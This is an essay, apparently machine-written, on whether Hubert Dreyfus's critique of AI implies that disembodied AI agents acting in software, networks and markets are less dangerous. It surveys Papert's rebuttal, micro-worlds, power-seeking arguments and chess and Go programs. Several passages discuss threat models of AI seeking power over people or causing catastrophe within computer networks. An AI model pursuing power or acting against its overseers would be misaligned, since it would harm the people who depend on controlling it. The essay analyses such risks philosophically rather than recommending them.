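# Are digital environments formal enough for AI to be dangerous without a body?

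## What did Dreyfus grant to machines, and what did he deny them?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later at the University of California, Berkeley. For more than three decades he argued that artificial intelligence, as its founders conceived it, would fail. He drew on Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people understand the world first by dealing with it and only afterwards by describing it. Dreyfus argued that computers do well when someone has fixed the rules and relevant facts beforehand, but badly when the work calls for a sense of what matters, which he traced to bodily and social life.

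Some writers now conclude from this that an AI without a living body is less dangerous than people fear, because it lacks what it would need to pursue open-ended goals. This is the embodiment argument. The digital reply is that an AI can act dangerously entirely within software, computer networks and financial markets, where nobody needs a body to act. The systems in question are mostly AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, acting through software tools, taking in the results and acting again. Whether the digital reply works depends on what kind of environments software, networks and markets are, and Dreyfus drew unusually detailed distinctions that can be used to decide that.

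### The AI he criticised

The AI of Dreyfus's day was symbolic. Its programs held strings of symbols that stood for things in the world, and rules for relating and changing those strings. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working at the RAND Corporation in California in the late 1950s, showed that a computer could do this in addition to calculating. Many researchers concluded that intelligence consisted of facts and rules, and that a machine given enough of both would be intelligent. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem.

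RAND also published Dreyfus's attack on AI research, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition and found that each had stalled after a striking early success. The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. In translation, researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars over the next ten years trying to get further. Researchers mostly saw such stalls as delays because they assumed that all intelligent behaviour lies on one continuum and that their programs were moving along it, but Dreyfus thought there was no such continuum.

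### Four areas of intelligent activity

He replaced it with four separate areas. In 1965 he listed the nonformal area second. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) moved it to the end and numbered the areas as in the table below. The table includes very different versions of tasks that share a name.

| Area | Games | Language and proof | Patterns | Kind of program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | "Geography" | Word-by-word translation | Fixed response to a rigid pattern | Decision tree, list search, template |
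| II. Simple-formal | Nim, tic-tac-toe | Proving theorems by a mechanical procedure | Reading a typed page | Algorithm |
| III. Complex-formal | Chess, Go | Proving theorems where no mechanical procedure exists | Finding complex patterns in noise | Search cut down by rules of thumb |
| IV. Nonformal | Riddles | Translating natural language in context | Recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |

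In associationistic activity, meaning and context make no difference. Dreyfus's purest case was learning nonsense syllables by rote. Another example is the game "Geography", in which each player names a country that begins with the last letter of the previous country's name. A player needs to know only a list of countries.

Areas II and III are both formal, meaning that their elements, permitted moves and relevant facts are all explicit in advance. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the best move depends only on the board and the rules. In a simple-formal domain, a computer can work through every possibility or follow a procedure that leads straight to the answer. Dreyfus liked to cite two programs that were given the same 52 theorems of elementary logic. The Logic Theorist, written by Newell, Shaw and Simon, used rules of thumb to search for proofs and proved 38 of the theorems. The logician Hao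 Wang wrote a program that used only an algorithm, and it proved all 52 in less than five minutes.

A complex-formal domain is just as explicit, but it is too large for a program to examine every possibility. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are about 30ⁿ sequences of n moves. Six moves already give 729 million sequences, and a game runs far longer. A program therefore has to discard most of them unexamined, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which. Dreyfus saw a problem with these heuristics, because programmers took them from human players, who judge a position as strong or weak, or see where an attack is brewing. He thought that in people such judgments rest on abilities that belong to the nonformal area. A difficulty that in principle concerns only everyday life therefore also arises in practice in chess.

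The nonformal area covers everyday activities that are regular but not governed by rules. Someone guessing a riddle, for example, isn't told which of the things he knows bear on the answer. He has to work out what is relevant before he has a definite problem to solve, and people learn to handle such problems from well-chosen examples. Dreyfus thought these activities more primitive than formal ones, since children master them before they can do logic, and he insisted that they were not the next level of complexity after chess. He worried that even a table showing the four areas side by side would encourage readers to rank them by complexity.

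The borders between the table's categories were less firm than they look. The 1965 report listed checkers with nim among the simple-formal games. By 1972 Dreyfus had removed it from that row, and he cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program to show that heuristics could work "to some extent" in the complex-formal area.

Dreyfus granted machines the first two areas, and said that in the simple-formal area artificial intelligence was possible in principle and in fact. He called the complex-formal area only partially programmable, and wrote that how far heuristics could go there before human abilities were needed was "an empirical question". He expected trouble, and thought he could already see it in the failure to produce a chess champion or to prove any interesting theorem. Machines have since done better than he expected, but his position did not require computers to fail at chess, because he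 held only the nonformal area to be closed to them.

He also granted that people and machines could do a good deal together. He thought a chess player who found the promising part of the board himself and left a computer to count out the moves would be formidable. He reported with approval that a theorem-proving program called SAM, for Semi-Automated Mathematics, had solved an open problem in lattice theory with a mathematician's help. The mathematician watched the results and judged what was relevant, throwing out unpromising formulas and putting in better ones.

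It is harder to say how strong the denial was. In the 1972 book he called the human way of being in a situation unprogrammable in principle "using presently conceivable techniques", but allowed that some future non-digital machine might have a place in the world as people do. Elsewhere in the book he went further, arguing that human needs are indeterminate in a way that no machine made of determinate states could simulate. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, was more careful. He conceded that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, and said only that its research programme had reached a dead end. He added that neural networks did not belong to that programme, because they adjust themselves to examples instead of following rules about the features of a domain. Language models are neural networks that run on digital computers, so the 1972 argument about determinate states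 would apply to them, but the 1992 verdict on symbolic AI would not.

### The relevance problem

Machines can't handle the nonformal area because of the relevance problem, which is how to tell which of indefinitely many facts bear on what one is doing without checking them all. Dreyfus first presented it as a dilemma, using the example of betting on a horse race. Endlessly many facts might decide the outcome, so a program that checks whether each one matters will never finish. If the programmer rules some out so that the program can finish, one of those will sooner or later decide the result.

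Dreyfus considered whether the program could sample the excluded facts at random, so that none would be permanently out of reach. This would work in chess, because a finite set of concepts determines every combination that can arise. Elsewhere, he argued, somebody would first have to give the program a list of the possibly relevant facts, or at least of the kinds of fact, and nobody can write such a list.

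Dreyfus also argued that telling a program what situation it is in would not settle what is relevant. In his example, a knife means different things in a kitchen, an operating theatre and a fight, so a program that encounters a knife must first establish the context. But it can recognise the context only by certain features, and knowing which features count depends on some wider context, which it must recognise in turn. The programmer can stop this regress by writing in his own sense of what is generally important. To match human flexibility, though, he would have to make explicit everything he takes for granted in being human, and Dreyfus thought that this only started the problem again.

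People hardly seem to notice any of this. In 1965 Dreyfus credited them with holding an infinity of facts at the edge of awareness, which does little more than restate the puzzle. His later answer was the background, the unstated skills, practices and familiarity that let people see what a situation calls for. In his 1998 article *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language*, he illustrated this with a sentence from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. After a boy finds the toy box he has been looking for, we read, "The box was in the pen." Readers take the pen to be a playpen. Bar-Hillel supposed that they know the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, and he concluded that a translating machine would need an encyclopedia of such facts. Dreyfus answered that knowing the sizes is not enough, because the same words whispered in a James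 Bond film might well mean that something very small is hidden in a writing pen. The context determines which facts count, and he thought that the sentence is not ambiguous to someone already in the situation.

If that is right, the background is know-how and cannot be turned into a set of beliefs, however large. Dreyfus held that any piece of it makes sense only in light of the rest, so nobody can even begin to write it out.

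The relevance problem is closely related to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of the logical approach to AI, named in 1969. The frame problem began as a technical puzzle. A program that reasons in logic about the effects of an action must also establish everything the action leaves unchanged. Moving a block does not change its colour, but the program cannot assume this, and it soon has too many rules to handle if it needs a separate one for every unchanged fact. Logicians have since found workable solutions to this narrow version. Philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, used the name for the broader problem of how any thinking thing can tell which of its beliefs a new event affects without going through all of them. In that sense, the frame problem is nearly the same as the relevance problem.

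In 1972 Dreyfus described the "large data base problem", the difficulty of storing a model of the world and finding the right part of it in time. He reported that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute who were simulating a mobile robot had spent 90 percent of their effort on simulating its surroundings. To get around the problem, they decided that it would be cheaper to build a real robot and let it look around, since the best record of the world is the world itself. Dreyfus found this interesting but insufficient, because a robot that looks things up still needs a way to pick out what is worth looking up. An AI agent that can open any file on a computer has much the same problem in choosing which files to open.

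### Papert's rebuttal

The fullest early reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT and a leader of its AI group. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a furious and often funny draft memo, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of making two errors throughout his work.

Papert called one of Dreyfus's arguments the superhuman human fallacy. Dreyfus had complained that a program which leaves out some factors will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that any other person will too, unless he is superhumanly quick, well informed and objective. No bettor considers infinitely many facts. Machines do lack "intelligence" if the word means never missing the decisive fact, but so do people. Dreyfus's dilemma does not show that a machine must fall short of what people actually manage.

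The other error was the unthinkable fallacy, the habit of declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how it would work. Dreyfus had argued that a computer could never settle the meaning of words in context, because each word helps to fix the context and the context fixes each word, so every word would have to be definite before any could be. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be settled before the other, yet a schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1. Dreyfus had found a similar circle in the idea of a chess piece being in danger, which depends on whether other pieces are in danger. Papert pointed out that programmers define things partly in terms of themselves every day. For example, the factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the definition comes to an end because the factorial of 0 is set at 1.

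Papert criticized Dreyfus's four areas just as harshly. Dreyfus had separated checkers from chess because, he said, a computer could look ahead as many as twenty moves in checkers. Papert calculated that even with only five choices at each turn, twenty turns give 5²⁰ sequences, and a machine checking a million of them per second would need more than a year. Checkers programs therefore had to take shortcuts too, so the two games differed only in degree. In Papert's view, Dreyfus asked only whether computers could play chess, when the sensible questions were which computers, how well, and with how much computing power.

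Dreyfus had also written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play one written by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert argued that this did not help him. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, then the earlier stalls in progress were bad evidence that a limit was near. If it was not, then the limit lay beyond ordinary human play, and nobody in the field needed to worry about it.

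Papert was right about the boundary, and his two equations refute the argument from circularity. His reply to the dilemma is less complete. The equations are easy because someone has already specified the unknowns and how they are related, which a formal domain provides and a riddle does not. Human bettors are fallible, but they sometimes notice an unlisted fact that matters, and the memo does not explain how a program might do the same. Dreyfus's argument still supports the claim that the relevant facts come with the problem in some domains, while finding them is part of the work in others.

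### SHRDLU and the word "own"

Within a few years Papert himself was saying something close to this. He and Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI project, applied for funding from ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) reported that AI was doing well on puzzles and games that have little connection to the rest of reality. They admitted that no program came close to a small child on problems involving space, time, economics or people's desires.

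Minsky and Papert's remedy was the micro-world, a small artificial domain that one can understand without knowing anything outside it. They called it a "fairyland" and wrote that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world. But they had a good argument for using such models. Suppose an engineer models a machine as if its parts were perfectly rigid and frictionless, and finds that at a certain frequency it offers infinite resistance to disturbance. The result is absurd, but from it he concludes that the real machine has a resonance somewhere near that frequency, and he builds a second, less simple model to study that range. False models can lead to the truth if one knows how to move between them, and Minsky and Papert hoped to build a collection of micro-worlds and learn how to move between those.

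Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, built the most admired micro-world. His program SHRDLU simulated a robot arm and a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a user could type commands and questions to it in English. Dreyfus reprinted part of a session and called the result strikingly natural. When told to pick up a big red block, the program first cleared away a green one on top of it. When told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were three, it printed that it did not understand which one the user meant. A few exchanges later it identified the right pyramid from the same phrase, because one had just come up in the conversation.

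The user then typed that the blue pyramid was his. He added that he owned the blocks that were not red, but nothing that supported a pyramid. SHRDLU stored the first statement as a fact and turned the second into two new rules for proving ownership. When he asked whether he owned the box, which had earlier been supporting a pyramid, it printed "no".

The answer was correct, but Dreyfus could cite Herbert Simon, whom he had often criticised in 1965, to argue that the program did not understand owning. Simon observed that it tested ownership only by checking whether an object had the tag "owned". To understand owning, it would have to be able, for example, to recall how it got a thing or check for a receipt, and to treat a request to move its own box differently from a request to move someone else's. Dreyfus thought the program would also have to understand that it could not own anything, any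 more than a table can, because it had no part in the community whose practices make owning what it is.

None of this mattered in the blocks world, where ownership was only a tag and the program handled that tag perfectly.

### Micro-worlds and sub-worlds

Dreyfus drew the general lesson in the introduction he wrote for the 1979 edition of his book. He defined a world as an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices in terms of which human activities make sense. He wrote that there is a children's world with blocks in it but no blocks world, because a set of facts about blocks, however closely related, is not a world in this sense.

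People do move among smaller worlds, such as business and the theatre, which Dreyfus called sub-worlds. He held that each is a local elaboration of the everyday world and takes that whole world for granted, unlike a component of a machine. Someone who did not know what it is to want something, to promise or to be cheated could not learn business first and pick up those things later.

From this he argued that micro-worlds could never be combined into the everyday world. Their designers made them intelligible by cutting every connection to anything outside, so joining two of them produces a larger domain that is still isolated. Sub-worlds would not need to be combined, because each already contains the everyday world.

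Minsky and Papert had expected the opposite. They took a scrap of a children's story in which a girl, Janet, tells a boy that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A program would have to recognize that she is criticizing the ball to get a better trade. It would miss this if it believed her or merely noted her low opinion of the ball. They began listing the concepts needed to understand the story, including time, space, owning, presents, pretending, the comparative value of food and toys, and a small diagram of anger with six causes. They admitted that the list seems endless at first, but concluded, "It is only large." In their view, new concepts eventually become harder to find and seem less necessary. They were convinced that fewer than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence in the real world.

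The disagreement is about whether such a list converges. Dreyfus called the belief that it does "totally unjustified", and thought that AI had borrowed it from physics. Physicists can study simple systems in isolation and put the pieces together later because the same few laws hold everywhere, but no one had shown that human affairs are built that way. Dreyfus also used Minsky and Papert's own examples against them. They had proposed a small self-contained theory of flattery for the fable of the fox who praises the crow's voice to make it drop its meat, but then remarked that the theory would be almost impossible to state for a reader with no notion of purpose or intention. Dreyfus took this remark to mean that the theory was not self-contained.

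Events in the 1970s supported Dreyfus. Adolfo Guzman's MIT program could pick out the separate solids in a line drawing of heaped blocks from how the lines met at the corners. David Waltz extended the method to shadows and cracks with great success, using a table of the few thousand ways lines can physically meet, but it was of no use for curved objects. Several people tried to enlarge SHRDLU and did not get far, and Winograd came to describe the programs of that period as brittle. In 1982 Minsky told a reporter that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

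That is good evidence against building common sense by hand, one domain at a time, but weaker evidence for Dreyfus's deeper claim that the background is not a list of any kind. Large projects fail for many reasons, and knowledge that is hard to write down need not be hard to acquire in other ways. Dreyfus partly accepted this when he welcomed neural networks, whose designers supply examples without specifying the features.

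The distinction between micro-worlds and sub-worlds does not depend on how that is settled, and it gives a test for any digital environment. Software, networks and markets run on explicit symbols and exact operations, but that is not enough to make them formal. Mathematics is as explicit as anything people do, and Dreyfus still counted it among the sub-worlds. He also put the proving of theorems among the formal activities. These classifications are consistent because whether a proof is valid depends on nothing outside the proof, while whether a theorem is worth proving depends on what mathematicians care about. Similarly, any program can read and change an "owned" tag in a company's records, but the consequences of changing it depend on people, who take ownership to mean more than a tag.

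So we need to examine the activity and ask where the facts that decide the next step are. If they are all inside the environment, it is a micro-world for that activity, and the digital reply succeeds on Dreyfus's own terms. If some of them lie in the purposes and practices of the people who use the environment, it belongs to a sub-world, and an AI agent working there faces the relevance problem even if it acts only on the computer.

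## How does the need for a body become a reason to worry less about AI?

Dreyfus wrote about what machines can understand, and a conclusion about danger requires further steps. People who conclude that disembodied AI is fairly safe seldom state all of those steps, but the argument they need is roughly as follows.

1. To cause a catastrophe by its own actions, an AI would have to pursue open-ended goals. It would have to keep working towards something through circumstances that nobody had set out for it.
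2. Pursuing such goals takes a sense of relevance.
3. That sense comes from embodied life, with its needs, its skills and its upbringing among other people.
4. Current AI systems have no such life.
5. So current AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by their own actions.

### Who holds which premise

Dreyfus accepted premises 2 and 3, and he accepted premise 4 for the computers of his time. In 1972 he argued that bodily needs give people their sense of the task at hand, and that the task makes some things stand out and others recede. Someone with a need often does not know at first what would meet it, but he searches and recognises it when he finds it. Dreyfus's example was a man who fell in love. The man did not need that particular woman before he met her, but falling in love changed his whole sense of what was important. A machine instead needs a programmer to give it a table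 of objectives that is specific from the start. The program must stop to consult this table, whereas a person's interest in a goal constantly guides what he notices.

Premise 1 and the conclusion are not his. He mentioned the fear of superintelligent computers in the 1972 book, but only to say that the real risk was "subintelligent human beings", people who come to think of themselves as machines and so become more like them. In 2012 he wrote that he saw no reason to think AI research was getting closer to the singularity, the supposed point at which machines overtake their makers. He compared the research to climbing a hill, which gives nobody reason to expect to reach the sky. He did not consider in either work how much damage a machine without common sense might do.

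Premise 1 comes from the people the argument is meant to answer. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review what they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, the claim that advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways in pursuit of their goals. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, breaks this argument into steps. On this argument, people will become able to build powerful AI systems that act as agents, and will have strong incentives to do so. Building safe ones will be much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

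The embodiment argument challenges the first step. If nobody can build such systems, the later steps don't matter. But defenders of the power-seeking argument offer goal pursuit as one way AI could cause a catastrophe, while premise 1 makes it the only way.

J. Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, argues in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, and that thought is grounded in the body and in society. He concludes that any goals a robot seems to have at best reflect its designer's wishes. A machine that cannot form its own goals would have no basis for trying to subjugate mankind unless an engineer had programmed it to.

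This is nearly the whole embodiment argument, yet Bishop thinks that existing AI is an existential threat. He fears "artificial stupidity", above all in weapons that choose their own targets and could escalate a border incident before anyone intervened. He gives an example from April 2011, when two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print book about flies cost more than 23 million dollars. Bishop accepts that machines, including these programs, have no goals of their own, and he rejects premise 1.

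In *The Myth of AI, Existential Threat, Why The Myth Persists*, Robert Hanna (2024), the editor of the journal *Borderless Philosophy*, gives ten arguments that no digital computer can match a human mind. One is Dreyfus's, though Hanna doesn't think it is enough. Dreyfus held that much skilled human thinking is unconscious, and Hanna believes this left engineers free to put off the problem of consciousness and imitate the unconscious part with neural networks. Hanna rules out this approach by holding that all thinking is conscious and that consciousness exists only in living organisms.

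Hanna holds that the false belief in machine intelligence is an existential threat. He warns that people who believe in it may hand control of nuclear and biological weapons to computers, and that people who rely on chatbots may lose their own ability to think. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Hanna objected that a pause implies starting again, and called for a permanent ban on giant AI experiments and chatbots. So even the strongest form of premise 3 is a reason to worry less about AI only if premise 1 is also true.

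### What counts as a body

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao concludes that the need for a body is a reason to worry less about AI. He grants that trading algorithms might lose billions and that killer robots might kill more efficiently than guns, but he regards these as ordinary engineering risks. He rejects fears of a superintelligence with intentions of its own.

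Rao's reason is that words such as "intelligence" and "intention" have a clear sense only for something that has experience. There must be something it is like to be that thing, as Thomas Nagel put it when writing about bats, and the experience must be of a world. Rao thinks a robot could have the beginnings of this because it is situated (it has a boundary and a place in space and time) and embodied (it is made of matter that it tries to protect or extend). He thinks a language model is neither. He compares its training data to a junk heap, and thinks text scraped from the internet is not about the world in the way an infant's visual field is. He therefore thinks the idea of a superintelligent GPT makes no more sense than Douglas Adams's superintelligent shade of the colour blue.

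Rao draws conclusions about what a system can do from what it experiences, but he gives little argument for doing so. Also, if a bank loses its customers' money to an AI agent, the money is lost whether or not the agent experiences anything.

The other difficulty is that he allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero had no body, and he calls Go a closed-world game, so his criterion seems to be an orderly experience of acting and finding out what happens. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, the models he had in mind, only produced text and pictures. An AI agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else is more like AlphaGo Zero in that respect, so his argument may not cover the systems now in question.

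Near the end of the essay, Rao calls putting an AI into a robot body a much more promising route to real experience. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied, in a response that a reader copied into the comments under the essay, that if powerful AI needs a body, people will build AI with bodies. He asked whether Rao believed that nobody would ever do this, that the resulting AI would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to, and he disagreed with all three. He argued that "never" is a very long time and that nobody has yet solved the problem of making sure an AI has safe goals. He thought such AI would be able to crush humanity because he expected people eventually to run something like the algorithms of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain, a hundred times faster and in billions of copies. Even an AI that had learned in a body could be copied this way, he argued,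 since the copies could have simulated bodies.

Byrnes does not challenge the first three premises. He points out that premise 4 is about current systems, so even if the argument is sound, it would reassure people only until someone built different ones. Rao does say that he finds the danger about as likely as the discovery that ghosts are real, but this only states how confident he is and offers no argument for Byrnes to answer.

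A better response is that robots have the wrong kind of body. Bishop writes that nobody can get real embodiment by installing a program in a "tin can robot". He and Slawomir Nasuto also considered robots steered by a culture of living neurons, and animals whose movements an experimenter controls, for instance by stimulating neurons with light. Although both contain living tissue, Bishop and Nasuto denied that either produces understanding, because the experimenter drives the behaviour rather than the creature's own metabolism.

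If that is the standard, premise 4 will stay true for a long time, but premise 3 becomes harder to believe. Someone who has never wanted or lost anything would plausibly miss a good deal about human life, but it is much less plausible that knowing which of a company's files are safe to delete depends on having a metabolism. A defender of the embodiment argument needs a sense of "body" that excludes the robots people can build and is still relevant to the work a dangerous AI would do. Dreyfus offers only limited help, because he never ruled out an artificial body made of components sufficiently like human ones.

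### An argument from mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, now in its second edition, but their argument depends much less on the body. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They argue that nobody can build an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, because human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run on a computer.

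Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict using logic and an extended version of Newton's mathematics. A review in the newsletter *The Hat Cupboard* gives cars and smartphones as examples of logic systems, and the climate, unemployment and the stock exchange as examples of complex ones. Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties, any one of which is enough to make a system complex. Complex systems evolve, and energy from outside drives them. Several forces act in them at once, and how their elements interact depends on which elements they are. Their behaviour varies with context and is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow large. They are also non-ergodic, which means roughly that even a very long record of such a system is not a fair sample of what it may do, and this is a problem for any program that learns from records.

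Landgrebe and Smith class every computer program, including ChatGPT, as a logic system. In their view, ChatGPT computes likely continuations of text and cannot deal with situations unlike those in its training data. They describe the impossibility as mathematical, but it depends on the mathematics known today. In the University at Buffalo's announcement of the first edition, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

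The argument's main weakness is the step from modelling a system to acting in it. People deal every day with other people, markets and the weather without an adequate mathematical model of any of them. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) argued that if coping with a complex system means doing as well as one would with an adequate model, people don't cope either, and if it means something less, the lack of a model doesn't show that a computer couldn't cope. He added that even if there are limits to how well computers can cope with their surroundings, they might still do better than people at many of the tasks involved in gaining power.

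Landgrebe and Smith replied that computers can outperform people at many tasks, but that seeking power requires a will, which chimpanzees have and computers can never have. Their safety conclusion then depends on the claim about the will rather than on the mathematics. That claim may be true, but an AI agent without a will can still do harm while pursuing an objective that a person gave it.

Arguments of this kind have also entered policy debates. In *The Myth of AGI*, Milton Mueller traced fears of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level in every domain, to three connected fallacies. A later version appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), with a subtitle that calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". If the danger lies only in general intelligence, and general intelligence is an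 illusion, regulators should focus on other risks. But that reasoning doesn't cover a system that could do great damage inside computer networks and was useless everywhere else, because such a system wouldn't have to count as general.

### Two digital replies

The digital reply starts from that possibility, but people use it to make two different claims, often in the same breath.

One claim is that digital environments are formal. Every file, command and price is an explicit symbol, so an AI can act on them just by calculating and searching well. A chess program can pursue checkmate through positions nobody has seen, without having had a childhood. If a computer network is like chess in this respect, premise 2 is false of it. Premise 3 could then be true and make no difference, because the work would not require what embodied life supplies.

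The other claim is that digital environments are not formal, because they depend on people's purposes, as Dreyfus's sub-worlds do. An AI acting there needs a background, but it can acquire one without a body, from text, training and practice in the environment. Someone who says this accepts premise 2 and rejects premise 3.

The two claims cannot both be true of the same activity, because if all the relevant facts are explicit, there is no background to acquire. A person might consistently hold the first about cracking a password and the second about running a company's servers, but then success at cracking passwords would be little evidence of an ability to run servers. Landgrebe and Smith's division is another reason to consider environments one at a time, since it puts a smartphone and a stock exchange on opposite sides although both run on software.

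If the formal claim is right, an AI's success should depend mainly on how much it can search and how accurately it calculates. Skills learned on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, should carry over to live systems of the same technical difficulty. When agents fail, it should be because they got something wrong that they could have read. A large drop in performance between test environments and real organisations would be evidence against the claim, especially if the failures involved tacit context, meaning things that everyone in the organisation knew and nobody had written down. So would work that passed every automatic check but that experienced colleagues still rejected.

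The claim about acquired background would gain support if agents without bodies handled such unwritten matters well, including in organisations unlike any in their training data, and improved with more training and practice. It would lose support if models kept making a certain kind of mistake about what matters just as often while improving in every other way, particularly if AI trained in robots stopped making it.

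A language model that judges relevance well may be drawing on embodied experience at second hand, because people with bodies wrote nearly all the text from which it learned. Dreyfus could then be right that the sense of relevance first comes from embodied experience. The embodiment argument would still fail, because premise 3 has to mean that an AI needs an embodied life of its own.

The test also depends on how intelligence is defined. Landgrebe and Smith use the philosopher Max Scheler's definition, under which an organism behaves intelligently when it responds to a new situation appropriately and suddenly, without trial and error. By that definition, an agent that tries forty commands until one works has shown no intelligence. But trial and error often takes little time or effort on a computer, and an intruder can still get into a network on the fortieth attempt.

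If agents make mistakes because they miss unwritten facts, that is evidence against the formal claim but not yet evidence for the embodiment argument. People who think background can be learned also expect beginners to make these mistakes. Defending premise 3 would require showing that agents keep making them however much they learn, and that they do so because they lack a body.

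## How far have machines got in large formal domains?

Dreyfus doubted that machines would get far in complex-formal domains such as chess, Go and much of mathematics. The possibilities multiply so fast that a program has to prune its search, and he thought people prune with abilities that nobody could write down as rules. In 1965 he called one of these abilities fringe consciousness. Before working through any moves, a chess player is dimly aware of the whole board, and this awareness draws him to the part where something is happening. A program can only work through moves, so it needs some other way to decide where to start.

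The evidence at the time supported him. A program at Los Alamos played legal chess on a six-by-six board in 1956. Nine years later, the only improvement Dreyfus could find was that machines now played on a full-sized board, though still badly. Progress in theorem proving looked no better. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program for school geometry, said in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. His own program was famous for a supposedly new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, around AD 300.

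### Fast search

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, thirty years later than Herbert Simon had predicted. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported that it examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second.

Besides speed, chess programs needed a way to prune the search that requires no judgment. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is considering a second. If it finds one reply to the second move that loses a rook, it can drop that move without looking at the other replies, because they cannot make the move any better. This is alpha-beta pruning, and it always gives the same answer as a full search. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking twelve moves ahead (counting both players' moves) means examining about 5 × 10¹⁷ sequences, which would take a machine at Deep Blue's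 top speed 84 years. If the program examines the strongest moves first, pruning cuts this to about 2 × 30⁶, or 1.5 billion, which takes the same machine seven seconds. Programmers knew the method in the 1950s, but their computers were too slow to benefit much from it.

Deep Blue still needed a way to score the positions where its search stopped. Its designers gave it about 8,000 features to look for, such as exposed kings and blocked pawns, and grandmasters helped tune it. So Dreyfus was right that programmers would have to borrow judgments from human players. But those judgments could be crude, because the machine applied them so many moves ahead.

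On PBS just after the match, Dreyfus said that computers would always win where brute calculation was possible but did miserably where relevance and meaning counted. This was a fair description of Deep Blue, which examined 100 million positions a second instead of picking out the promising part of the board as a master does.

### Learning to judge a position

This approach worked poorly for Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so even with perfect pruning, a twelve-move search at Deep Blue's speed would take four weeks. Also, nobody had managed to write down what makes a Go position good, and strong players often say only that a shape looks right.

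AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, learned to evaluate positions instead. David Silver and his colleagues first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from their games. The program then played against itself, and a second network learned from those games to estimate who would win from any position. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

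AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. During training, the program uses these to guide a short search, plays the move the search favours, and continues to the end of the game. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual result. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

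Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess for nine hours, using several thousand specialised chips. They reported that after four hours it overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional chess programs. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

The network does much the same job as the way of seeing the board that Dreyfus said was missing. It picks out a few moves as worth considering without first listing the consequences of all the others, and nobody told it what to look for. But a person examines far fewer positions than 60,000 a second, so the program's strength might still come mainly from search. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 by training a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations and having it play the move it scored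 highest, without looking any further ahead. That network reached grandmaster level in fast games against people online.

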